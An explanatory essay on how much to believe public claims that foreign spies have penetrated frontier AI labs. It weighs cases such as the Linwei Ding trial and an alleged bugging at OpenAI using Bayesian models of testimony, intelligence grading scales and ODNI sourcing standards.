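# How much to believe claims that foreign spies have penetrated frontier AI labs

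## What has been claimed and what "penetrated" can mean

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Their assets are mostly information, which a thief can copy without removing anything. Since early 2024, investors, security commentators and former lab employees have said publicly that foreign intelligence services, above all China's, already have informants or network access inside these companies. Some call this almost certain. Almost none have published anything an outsider could check, and their claims do not all mean the same thing.

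Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made his version of the claim in a public quarrel with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI (Hetzner, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*). The longest treatment, *America’s Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), came a year later from the consultancy Gladstone AI. It was mainly about how the US government might run and secure a national project to build superintelligence, but it also concluded that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) was very probably inside the labs already. Within two months, similar claims came from Joshua Steinman, who handled cyber policy at the White House in Donald Trump's first term, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The most recent came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic,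 who resigned in September 2026 and made his claim on a podcast (NDTV, *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*).

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Marc Andreessen | He assumes that all the American labs are fully penetrated and that China downloads their research and code every night | None; he called it his assumption |
| April 2025 | Gladstone AI | "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated" | Unnamed interviews and a handful of public cases |
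| May 2025 | Joshua Steinman | In substance, that a foreign state already has people or access inside the leading labs | None published; an argument from weak defences |
| June 2025 | Alexandr Wang | In substance, the same | None published; an argument from weak defences |
| October 2026 | Jacob Coxon | China has spies at OpenAI and at Anthropic; he is "90% sure" | None |

Coxon's claim spread quickly and met some resistance. The Taiwanese news site UDN, relaying the South China Morning Post in *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, noted that he had offered no evidence and quoted Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, who thought the statement very irresponsible. Coxon declined to identify any employee and told the host that he did not want a witch-hunt, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026).

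### The public record

Two real cases are often cited to support these claims, but neither comes close to a state-backed spy inside a lab.

In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a group with apparent ties to China, had tried to plant malware on its employees' computers. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) reports that the group posed as a ChatGPT user and sent staff customer-support emails with infected attachments. Opening an attachment would have let the group take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI said its existing controls stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes.

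The campaign confirms that somebody, probably in China, wanted to get into OpenAI, which few people doubted. It is not evidence of access, since OpenAI says its defences held. But a company can only disclose the attempts it notices, so this failure doesn't show that other attempts failed too. Harris and Harris, who call the group "Diplomatic Specter", cite the campaign in a footnote that begins by saying the security worries of lab insiders "were justified", but they don't mention that the campaign failed.

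The case of Linwei Ding is more serious. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the indictment, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, then downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company. The files, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Prosecutors put more than 2,000 pages before the jury. They also said he was seeking investors in China during this time, first for one start-up and then for his own, Zhisuan, and that he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be at the office.

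In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage, unlike trade-secret theft, requires a link to a foreign state, as The Next Web explained in *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts and left the theft counts in place. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison.

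The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, and on 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Ding, including Zhisuan, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is also appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The state link failed in court because the judge's order was based on what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files, from May 2022 to April 2023. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the order. The most direct public sign of a government connection came later. Towards the end of 2023, he applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme. The US Department of Justice has quoted his application, in which he proposed to help bring China's computing infrastructure up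 to the international level. After the verdict, the department also maintained that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. His lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

The case still shows that one employee, at the company that owns Google DeepMind, could carry off a large body of confidential engineering documents over about a year. That is good evidence of weak protection against insiders, at least at Google at that time. Nobody has proved that the Chinese state sent him or received anything from him, and the list of what he took contains no trained model. But Chhabria applied the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A forecaster uses a lower standard, and may think a state connection fairly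 likely without contradicting the ruling.

Distillation is often confused with penetration and should be kept separate. A developer distils a model by sending it a great many questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. Any customer can get those answers without access to the lab's internal systems. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, a charge that China's Commerce Ministry called groundless, as WYSO reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The accusation may well be right, but it would not support the claim that there are spies at Anthropic. Coxon brought up spying and distillation in the same interview, so a listener could easily mistake distillation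 for proof of spying.

### Levels of compromise

Most of the confusion comes from the word "penetrated", which can mean anything from one talkative employee to the loss of everything a lab has. Sorting these meanings first requires knowing what spies could steal from a lab.

The obvious target is the model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Someone who copies them and has suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it, and can train it further to remove the developer's safeguards.

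Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and findings that make training cheaper or the resulting models better, such as a change to the model's design, a recipe for preparing the training data, or the knowledge that some expensive idea does not work. A thief who has only the secrets must still build and train a model. But many of these secrets are short enough for an engineer to explain in conversation, whereas weights fill very large files.

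With those two terms in hand, the possible meanings come apart as follows.

- Targeted: a state has tried to get in. It may have failed.
- Vulnerable: a capable state could get in if it tried. It may never have tried.
- One informant: at least one person inside the lab passes information to a state, valuable or otherwise.
- Network intrusion: a state's hackers have entered the lab's computer systems. How far they got is a further matter.
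- Algorithmic secrets taken: a state has obtained unpublished methods of real value, through a person or a network.
- Model weights taken: a state has copied at least one important model.
- Continuing access to everything: a state can read the lab's research, code and models as the lab produces them.

These meanings do not form a sequence in which each implies the one before. SweetSpecter targeted OpenAI and failed, while another lab might be vulnerable and never be attacked. An informant in the finance department may never see any training code, and a former employee can take methods to a new job or a foreign state without anyone hacking the network. But some of the meanings do include others. If a state has continuing access to everything, then it has an informant or an intrusion, so continuing access to everything cannot be more probable than an informant or an intrusion. Someone who is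 90% sure that there is an informant need not be as sure that the weights were stolen.

Andreessen makes the strongest claim, since nightly downloads of all research and code would mean continuing access to everything at every lab. His better-remembered comparison with Swiss cheese describes only vulnerability. So does Elon Musk's remark, reported by Hetzner, that it "would certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their IP". Musk's remark doesn't endorse the claim of nightly downloads, which is much harder to believe than the claim that the labs are vulnerable.

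Harris and Harris move between levels of penetration within a page. In their executive summary, they call frontier research "vulnerable to espionage and sabotage" and then say every lab is almost certainly penetrated, without defining the word. In the introduction, they make a claim at the weights level, relaying from lab insiders interviewed for an earlier investigation that the weights of leading models "were being regularly" stolen by state actors. Elsewhere they sketch a future in which China watches an American lab close in on superintelligence and only then takes what it needs, which would fit a state that is already inside but has held back. The safest reading of their claim that every lab is penetrated is that each has an informant or an intrusion, which is the presence level. The claim that weights have been stolen is far stronger and needs its own evidence.

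Coxon claims, with 90% confidence, that there is at least one informant at each of two companies. He added that China could take the research at any time and catch up with the United States. This second claim is about what China is able to do. He did not say that China had the weights of Claude or GPT.

Steinman and Wang likewise claim presence, whether by informant or intrusion, and both infer it from the labs' poor defences. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has relayed a similar remark from security experts at the major labs. As the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez quotes it, they tell him that "we're probably penetrated by the CCP already", and that if the CCP really wanted something it could take it. The first part is a guess about presence. Security staff are presumably much better placed to make the second, which is a judgement about vulnerability.

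### What the RAND levels measure

People arguing about these claims also often cite a standard scale for labs' defences. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study from the US research institute RAND, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a lab at that level could probably keep from stealing its model weights.

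- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional attackers who put moderate effort into any one target.
- SL3: criminal syndicates, and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of the leading state cyber services.
- SL5: the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The last two differ mostly in how much effort the attacker makes. An intelligence service has many targets, and a lab that can withstand the effort the service puts into an ordinary one may still be penetrated if a government makes getting that lab's model one of its top priorities.

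A lab at SL3 is by definition vulnerable to states, but the rating doesn't show whether a state has got in. Judging that would require knowing who tried, how hard and when, which the scale doesn't measure. The scale also covers only the security of weights. A lab could protect its weights well enough for SL4 and still employ someone who describes next year's training method to a friend with ties to a foreign intelligence service. A low rating therefore makes the claim about weights more plausible without confirming it, and a high rating would be weak evidence against a claim like Coxon's, which is about people.

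### "The labs": at least one, or all of them

The claims also differ over how many labs they cover, and here the numbers swing much more than intuition suggests.

If each of five labs independently had a 30% chance of harbouring a state's informant, the chance that none has one would be $0.7^5$, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one does would be about 83%. The chance that all five do would be $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. The 30% is illustrative, and nobody has measured the real figure. Someone who held this view of each lab should agree that there are spies in American AI labs but dismiss the claim that every American AI lab has one.

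Independence is a convenient assumption but probably a false one. A government that decides to recruit inside one lab will likely try the others, and staff move between labs, as Coxon did. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that a state has mounted a serious recruiting effort across the industry. If it has, each lab has a 60% chance of having an informant, and if it has not, none does. Each lab's overall chance is still 30%, but the chance of at least one informant across the five labs is now about 49%, and the chance that all five have one is about 4%. These two probabilities get closer as the correlation between labs increases, and with perfect correlation both are 30%.

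Coxon gave a 90% probability of spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose the two cases are independent and equally likely. If he meant that both companies have spies, he needs to be about 95% sure of each. If he meant at least one of them, 68% for each is enough. His wording suggests he meant both, but he was speaking on a podcast and may not have had the distinction in mind.

Harris and Harris wrote that "all" the labs are "almost certainly" penetrated. If "almost certainly" means 95%, again only for illustration, and five labs are again treated as independent, they must be about 99% sure that each lab is penetrated, including the one with the best security. The claim that at least one lab is almost certainly penetrated would require only about 45% per lab. If the penetrations are correlated, the claim about all the labs requires less than 99% per lab, but never less than 95%, because it cannot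 be more probable that every lab is penetrated than that any particular one is.

The public cases are almost entirely evidence for the weaker statement. A thief at Google and a failed phishing campaign against OpenAI give some reason to think that a state could get into some lab at some point. They provide very little evidence about whether a state is inside Anthropic today, which would also have to be true for a claim about all the labs to hold.

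## How far a claim should move a belief

Few outsiders will ever see an intruder's traces in a lab's systems, so a forecaster mostly has to work from what people like Andreessen and Coxon say. Some people would say there are spies in the labs even if there were none. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, shows how much to discount a claim for that possibility.

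### Bayes' rule for testimony

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Call the forecaster's probability before hearing a claim the prior, and the probability afterwards the posterior. Then

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{speaker says it} \mid \text{it is true})}{P(\text{speaker says it} \mid \text{it is false})}$$

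The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the speaker was just as likely to make the claim whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the forecaster's belief should not change.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a foreign state has an informant in at least one American frontier lab. (The numbers in this example are made up.) An investor who has warned about China for years then says on television that the labs are full of spies. The forecaster thinks the investor had a 50% chance of saying this if there is an informant and a 40% chance if there isn't, because the investor argues from general suspicion and would hardly know the difference. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.875 and the probability from 60% to about 65%.

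Suppose instead that a former security engineer says her team caught a contractor passing training code to a foreign consulate in March and that the company told the FBI. Her old colleagues, the company and the FBI could all contradict her. If she is ten times more likely to say this when there is an informant than when there isn't, the odds that there is one rise to 15 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

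The engineer's story was very improbable beforehand, with perhaps one chance in a hundred if there is an informant and one in a thousand if there is not. It is still much stronger evidence than the investor's remark, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. The detail in her story is not enough to make the ratio high, because a liar can invent detail. The informant code-named Curveball gave detailed but fabricated accounts of Iraqi weapons programmes, which became a significant part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. A specific story has a high ratio when other people can check it and the speaker would face consequences for being wrong.

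The same arithmetic applies when a speaker says nothing. If the investor had a 0.5 chance of speaking up when the claim is true and a 0.4 chance when it is false, his silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.6, which lowers the forecaster's estimate from 60% to about 56%. Averaging over speech and silence, the forecaster expects to end up at 60%, where they began. So someone who was already sure that the investor would speak up has no reason to change their estimate when he does.

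A forecaster should not adopt a speaker's confidence either. Coxon's "90% sure" would count for a lot if he had seen something that the forecaster had not, but if he reached 90% from the same news stories as everybody else, it mainly reflects a different reading of them.

Priors matter just as much, so two people who agree on how good a piece of testimony is can still reach very different conclusions. A forecaster who starts at 10% should go to about 12% after the investor's remark and to about 53% after the engineer's story.

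### Learning about the claim and the speaker together

Both calculations treated the speaker's reliability as known, which it seldom is. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) examines the two leading models of a hearer who has to judge the claim and the speaker at the same time. In its opening example, Anna sees a distant acquaintance endorse the claim that vaccinating children causes autism. If she previously thought him reliable, she should now find the claim a little more probable. But because she thought the claim was false, she should also consider him less reliable.

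The simpler model comes from Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). It has only two kinds of speaker. A reliable one affirms the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false, without error. An unreliable one might as well be tossing a coin, and affirms the claim with probability $a$ whatever the truth. Let $r$ be the hearer's probability that the speaker is reliable, and $h$ the prior probability of the claim. If the claim is true, the speaker affirms it with probability $r + (1-r)a$. If it is false, only an unreliable speaker would affirm it, so the probability is $(1-r)a$. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

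$$1 + \frac{r}{(1-r)\,a}$$

The investor's 0.5 and 0.4 fit this model if the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance the investor knows, and that otherwise the investor would make the claim about 44% of the time.

Trust changes as well. After hearing the claim affirmed, the hearer's probability that the speaker is reliable becomes

$$\frac{hr}{hr + (1-r)\,a}$$

which is lower than $r$ exactly when $h$ is less than $a$. The reason is simple. A reliable speaker affirms only what is true, so the hearer expects a reliable speaker to affirm this claim with probability $h$. An unreliable speaker affirms it with probability $a$. When $h$ is the smaller number, the statement is more typical of unreliable speakers, and hearing it should make the hearer suspect that this is one of them.

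The table applies this to two claims from the first section, with invented priors. In each row the hearer starts with 50% trust in the speaker, and $a$ is 0.5.

| Claim | Prior | Posterior | Trust in the speaker afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one lab has an informant | 60% | 82% | 55% |
| A state copies every lab's research and code every night | 5% | 14% | 9% |

The likelihood ratio is 3 in both rows. The claim about nightly copying nearly triples in probability but remains improbable, and the speaker loses almost all his credibility. His next claim on an unrelated matter would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. On these priors, Andreessen's version should reduce trust in a speaker far more than Coxon's should.

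If an unreliable speaker would almost always make the claim because it suits him, $a$ is close to 1, and even a plausible claim lowers trust in the speaker.

The model assumes that a reliable speaker knows whether the claim is true, which fits espionage badly. Nobody working at a lab can know that it has no spies, and an honest employee may well miss one who is there. If a reliable speaker notices an existing informant only a fifth of the time, and otherwise says nothing, the ratio in the table drops from 3 to 1.4. So an honest speaker's chance of noticing an informant matters about as much as their honesty.

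Erik Olsson's model (2011) replaces the two types of speaker with a continuous range, from people who are always right to people who are always wrong. The hearer assigns probabilities across that range. If the speaker's chance of being right, averaged over those probabilities, is $m$, the likelihood ratio is $m/(1-m)$, so 5/9 gives the investor's 1.25 and 10/11 gives the engineer's 10. If $m$ is below one half, the hearer treats each statement as evidence that it is false.

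That can happen quickly. Suppose a hearer's average estimate of a speaker's reliability is 2/3, with each level of reliability given a probability proportional to that level. One claim with a 5% prior lowers the average to 0.52. A second, equally unlikely claim on an unrelated subject lowers it to 0.42, and from then on the hearer should become less worried about spies whenever this person reports them. That seems wrong for most loose talk about the labs. A commentator who exaggerates is a poor guide to whether a lab has been penetrated, but his exaggerations aren't evidence that it is secure. Bovens and Hartmann's lower limit, at which a statement is no evidence either way, suits this subject better unless there is reason to suspect deliberate deception.

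People seem to revise trust in roughly this way. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, gave volunteers short scenarios on six topics. In one, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommended plenty of fluids or valium for a severe cough. Ninety-nine people rated how convincing the claim was, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after learning who made it. A reliable source raised the rating by about 1.8 points, and an unreliable one lowered it by about 0.7, as Olsson's model allows. Another 131 people rated the speaker's reliability, which rose by about 0.45 points after an expected claim and fell by about 1.1 after an unexpected one.

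Collins and colleagues repeated both studies with 79 online workers in each and got the same results, except for the last one. The drop after an unexpected claim shrank to 0.2, too small to distinguish from no effect. A related experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supported Bovens and Hartmann's model, so the experiments disagree on which of the two models describes people better. The experiments also cannot settle how people ought to reason.

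### What is wrong with these models

The most serious problem is that hearers judge the speaker by their own opinion. Merdes and colleagues contrast this with judging a source by outcomes, as with a pregnancy test, where the manufacturer can find out which women were pregnant and count the errors. The outcome is hardly ever known for claims that a lab is penetrated. Suppose two forecasters both start with 50% trust in Coxon, with $a$ again at 0.5, but one puts the chance of spies at 30% and the other at 70%. After the same podcast, the first forecaster's trust in him falls to about 38% and the second's rises to 58%, though neither has learned anything about his record. A truthful insider with surprising news would lose as much trust as a fantasist.

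Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that hearers' beliefs can also move further apart without their view of the claim affecting how they judge the evidence. They only need to start with different opinions of the source. This might explain part of the argument over penetration, since people who admire the labs' critics and people who distrust those critics hear the same interview and may both update correctly, given their prior opinions of the critics.

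Hearers usually update after each statement, then carry their new belief in the claim and their new trust in the speaker over to the next one. But after the first statement, the two depend on each other, because the speaker is probably reliable if the claim is true and certainly unreliable if it is false. A hearer who treats them as independent will weigh the next statement wrongly.

A forecaster who reaches 82% after hearing the 60% claim from the table should stay there if the same speaker repeats it a week later, because people repeat themselves. Updating again, with the new trust in the speaker treated as independent, would raise the forecast to about 94%. The full calculation within the model gives 88%, which is still too high because it assumes that an unreliable speaker tosses a new coin each week to decide what to say.

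The step-by-step method also makes the result depend on the order in which reports arrive, which is hard to defend. The full calculation avoids that, but Merdes and colleagues point out that it applies the original level of trust to every report, so what the hearer learns about the speaker along the way never affects belief in the claim. They conclude that neither model solves the bootstrapping problem of how a hearer who knows nothing else about a source could come to trust it with good reason.

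For claims about the labs, the models are most useful for checking which way a belief should move. They show that an extravagant claim should lower trust in the speaker, and that an honest speaker without access to the facts provides little evidence. To judge how far to trust Coxon, a forecaster needs evidence from outside the claim, such as whether his earlier statements about the labs proved correct.

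### The Admiralty grades

Intelligence services face the same problem every day and handle it by grading reports. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) studied the Admiralty Code, a grading system that defence and security organisations have used widely since the 1940s. An officer gives each incoming report a letter that rates its source and a number that rates its content. The wording below is from the version the US Army used in the 1970s.

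| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a grade, as with a source who has never reported before, so they are not the lowest ratings on the scale.

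The letter is supposed to reflect the source's record, and the number how well the content fits with everything else known. Officers are supposed to judge the two separately but often don't. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) cites an Army field exercise in which 87% of the graded reports had matching grades, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2, too many for that grade to separate good reports from bad.

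Samet tested how people read the grades by giving 37 Army captains, near the end of a course for intelligence officers, the same written tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task they saw pairs of reports, one with the better letter and the other with the better number, and picked the report they thought more likely to be true. They chose the one with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

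The captains also gave the probability that a report with a given grade was true, averaging 96% for an A1 report and 14% for an E5. The average was 38% for improbable news from a completely reliable source (A5) and 75% for confirmed news from an unreliable source (E1). One step down in the number lowered the probability by about 15 percentage points, and one step down in the letter lowered it by about 7. But individual captains disagreed a lot. "Fairly reliable" on its own meant anything from 40% to 80% depending on the captain, and so did "possibly true". The captains mostly agreed on which grades were better than which, but someone passing on a C3 could not tell what probability the reader would take from it.

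Kelly and colleagues asked 74 Canadian and British analysts, and then 175 members of the public, to rate graded information without being told what the information was. In their ratings, the letter and the number counted about equally for most purposes. The analysts rated E1 as more likely to be accurate than A5, in line with the captains, but rated A5 as more trustworthy.

In two earlier experiments, David Mandel, Daniel Irwin and colleagues (2023) found that people were less consistent on a second reading when the letter and number conflicted. When Kelly, Mandel and their co-authors reanalysed those data with a different measure of error, the pattern disappeared. They suspect that the original measure produced it, but consider the matter unsettled.

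The number poses another problem, more for forecasters than for soldiers, because it is already a kind of posterior. It records a judgment of whether the information is true, made after weighing it against everything else. A forecaster who starts at 60% because espionage against the labs seems plausible, then reads "probably true" and moves up again, may be counting the same plausibility twice. Samet proposed replacing both grades with a single probability that the report is true, which would be clearer but would not remove the risk of double counting.

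### What US analysts must disclose

American intelligence agencies also have rules for the reports that analysts write from such material. According to the National Intelligence University, the rules grew partly out of the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, one of several estimates that expressed confidence without explaining it. Congress demanded improvements in 2004, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued Directive 203 in 2007. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015).

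Directive 203 requires analysts to describe whatever affects the quality of their sources, including access, expertise, motivation, possible bias and the chance of deception. It also requires them to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. Andreessen at least met the second requirement, since he labelled his claim an assumption.

The directive also defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%, "very likely" as 80% to 95%, and "almost certainly" as 95% to 99%. Gladstone AI is not bound by these definitions, but a reader from the intelligence world would take its "almost certainly" to mean at least 95%. On this scale, Coxon's 90% would be only "very likely".

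Analysts must keep likelihood separate from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgment is, and ODNI forbids putting the two in the same sentence. Someone might think it likely that a lab has an informant but have low confidence in that judgment, because it rests on a general view of Chinese espionage and no information about the lab itself. Likelihood and confidence aren't completely independent, though. As Kelly and colleagues point out, a 99% probability leaves so little room for error that holding it with low confidence makes no sense.

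ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite the most original source they can use, so that readers can trace a judgment to its origin. Analysts must also describe the source's strengths and weaknesses where these bear on the judgment. The directive encourages them to include a short summary of all the evidence, covering which sources matter most and which truly corroborate or contradict one another.

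Almost none of the public claims about the labs would meet the sourcing standard in Directive 206. That isn't always the speaker's fault, because the directive also requires agencies to remove the sourcing before they publish an analysis. When an agency names no sources in public, that is therefore no sign that it has none. But the public has to judge the claim without information that, under the directive, is necessary for judging it.

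### Grading one claim

Suppose a software engineer left a frontier lab eight months ago and now says on a podcast that a foreign state has an informant there. He heard this from a friend on the security team. He gives no name, date or incident, and he has never spoken publicly about espionage before.

His letter should be F, because the letter grades a source's record of accurate reports and he has none. Having worked at the lab and sounding sensible are not enough for a B. The number 3 seems right, because the Ding case and the attempt on OpenAI make an informant believable, but nothing confirms this one. If he had said that the state already had the weights of every model, 4 would be fairer.

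F3 leaves out most of what a forecaster would want to know. A description in the style of Directive 206 is more informative: "The source is a former engineer who had access to training code but not to security investigations. He is repeating something he heard from one unnamed colleague at least eight months ago, and he has not explained his reasons for doing so."

To reach a probability, the forecaster must still estimate the two likelihoods. If there is an informant in some American lab, the friend may have come across the case and mentioned it, and the engineer may have decided to repeat it. But the informant might be at another lab, or nobody might have noticed. If there is no informant, security staff still talk about their suspicions, and a remark like "we have to assume they're in here" can get repeated as fact. If the chance of hearing this story is 6% with an informant and 4% without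 one, the ratio is 1.5, and a forecaster at 60% goes to 69%.

The security engineer who described the contractor and the consulate would also get an F, because she has no record either, and her story might get no better than a 3 until someone had checked it. Yet the likelihood ratio for her report was 10. The two reports would then carry the same grade, even though she was there when her team caught the contractor and he is repeating what a friend told him.

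## What former lab staff are in a position to know

Both of these engineers worked inside a lab, and most listeners would find them more credible for it. But they differ in their basis of knowledge, meaning how each came to believe the claim. The basis of knowledge also matters for the two best-known former employees who have warned about foreign spies, Jacob Coxon and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who left OpenAI in 2024. Both know a lot about how the labs work, but it is much less clear that either would know about a spy.

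### Seeing, hearing and inferring

An employee might find a login from an unexpected country in the access records, hear the head of security describe a case, or get an offer of money for a training recipe. She can still be mistaken, since most strange logins come from colleagues on holiday. But her account of such an event is some evidence of spying, because these events should be rarer in a lab that has no spies.

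An employee might also hear colleagues talk. This could be anything from a friend in security describing an investigation in confidence to the whole office joking about who works for Beijing.

A former employee might also infer that spies have penetrated the lab. He knows that hundreds of people can read the code and that nobody checked his background, so he concludes that any competent intelligence service must be inside by now. But the lab would look just as careless if no service had ever tried. An outsider who was told about these security practices could draw the same conclusion equally well.

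"There are spies here" sounds the same in all three cases, and speakers seldom say which one applies. Their old job gives some indication.

| Job | Could see | Could hear | Could infer from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model researcher | A stranger's approach, a suspicious email, a colleague's odd questions | Company announcements and gossip | How many people can read the research, and how freely they talk about it |
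| Security engineer | Alerts, access records and equipment in their own cases | Colleagues' cases and some government warnings | What the monitoring would catch and what it would miss |
| Executive | Very little at first hand | Briefings from security staff, lawyers and the FBI | Which protections the company turned down, and why |

Secondhand knowledge is sometimes better than firsthand. An executive may know about every case in the company without having examined a single log, because investigators have briefed her. A security engineer may know one case thoroughly and nothing about the others. Researchers usually know the least about whether anything has been stolen, although they know the most about what is worth stealing.

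Security staff, too, may fail to recognise a foreign state's agent if they have never caught one. Lohn told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that American AI developers are often "relative upstarts" with little experience of sophisticated espionage (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026).

### How OpenAI handled a suspected spy

On 30 September 2026, a specialist team checking an OpenAI conference room for surveillance equipment found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). Executives used the room for confidential meetings. OpenAI concluded that somebody had hidden the device there, in toilet paper, on about 28 September, according to The Western Journal's *FBI Says Saudi OpenAI Employee Bugged Company to Spy on Top Executives* (2026), which draws on the Justice Department's account.

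OpenAI traced the recorder to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer on its product team, and went to the FBI. Prosecutors say cameras filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October, and that a bag of his in the building held a similar device. OpenAI restricted his access in stages before suspending it, and agreed with the FBI on when to dismiss him to avoid disrupting the investigation. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and the public learned of the arrest on 13 October. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, remarks on how quickly the FBI worked.

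Alfozan was still in the building at least five days after the search. Telling his colleagues about it would have risked warning him, so a model researcher at OpenAI could have eaten lunch near him that week without knowing about the search.

Even the investigators did not know everything about the case of the arrested Saudi OpenAI employee. He was charged with intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes The Washington Post, which noted that prosecutors had not charged him with foreign espionage and that the government had not said whether he acted for a state. The FBI has since considered economic espionage charges, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*.

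Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, adds that Alfozan had often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to work on AI in Saudi Arabia. But the FBI acknowledged that he might not have acted for the Saudi authorities. After his bail hearing on 19 October, OpenAI was still trying to establish what he had obtained and whether this was corporate or state espionage, even though it had the recorder, his work equipment and the FBI's help. A researcher who heard a rumour about him would have had far less evidence.

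If the allegations are true, this case comes closer than the Ding case to an informant in a frontier lab, because somebody bugged OpenAI's executives. But it has no known connection to China, and no one has proved a link to the Saudi state.

Office talk can tell a researcher something about such cases, but how much depends heavily on what people are talking about. In an invented example, a lab has 5,000 staff, 40 of whom know that it has found an informant, and a researcher talks regularly to 100 colleagues. On average, 0.8 of those colleagues will know. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of letting it slip to him, he has about a 1.6% chance of hearing. Labs also investigate people who turn out to be innocent, so he has, say, a further 0.4% chance of hearing about a case like that, whether or not there is an informant.

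If the researcher says "someone in security told me about a particular case", the likelihood ratio is 2% divided by 0.4%, or 5. If the lab finds only half of its informants, the ratio falls to 3. But if he reports only that people joke about spies, and people joke just as much in labs that have none, the ratio is 1. Jokes may be a little more common in careless labs, which are also easier to penetrate. In that case the carelessness is the real evidence, and he could describe it directly.

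### Jacob Coxon

Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). He worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The best pretraining methods are among a lab's most valuable algorithmic secrets, so he was the kind of employee a foreign service would want to recruit. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026 (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026) and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

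He made the claim about spies the following month on the PBD Podcast, hosted by the entrepreneur Patrick Bet-David. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* quotes him bringing up the spies to argue that the United States gains little from pulling ahead. When Bet-David asked how sure he was, he said 90% and added that it was almost certain.

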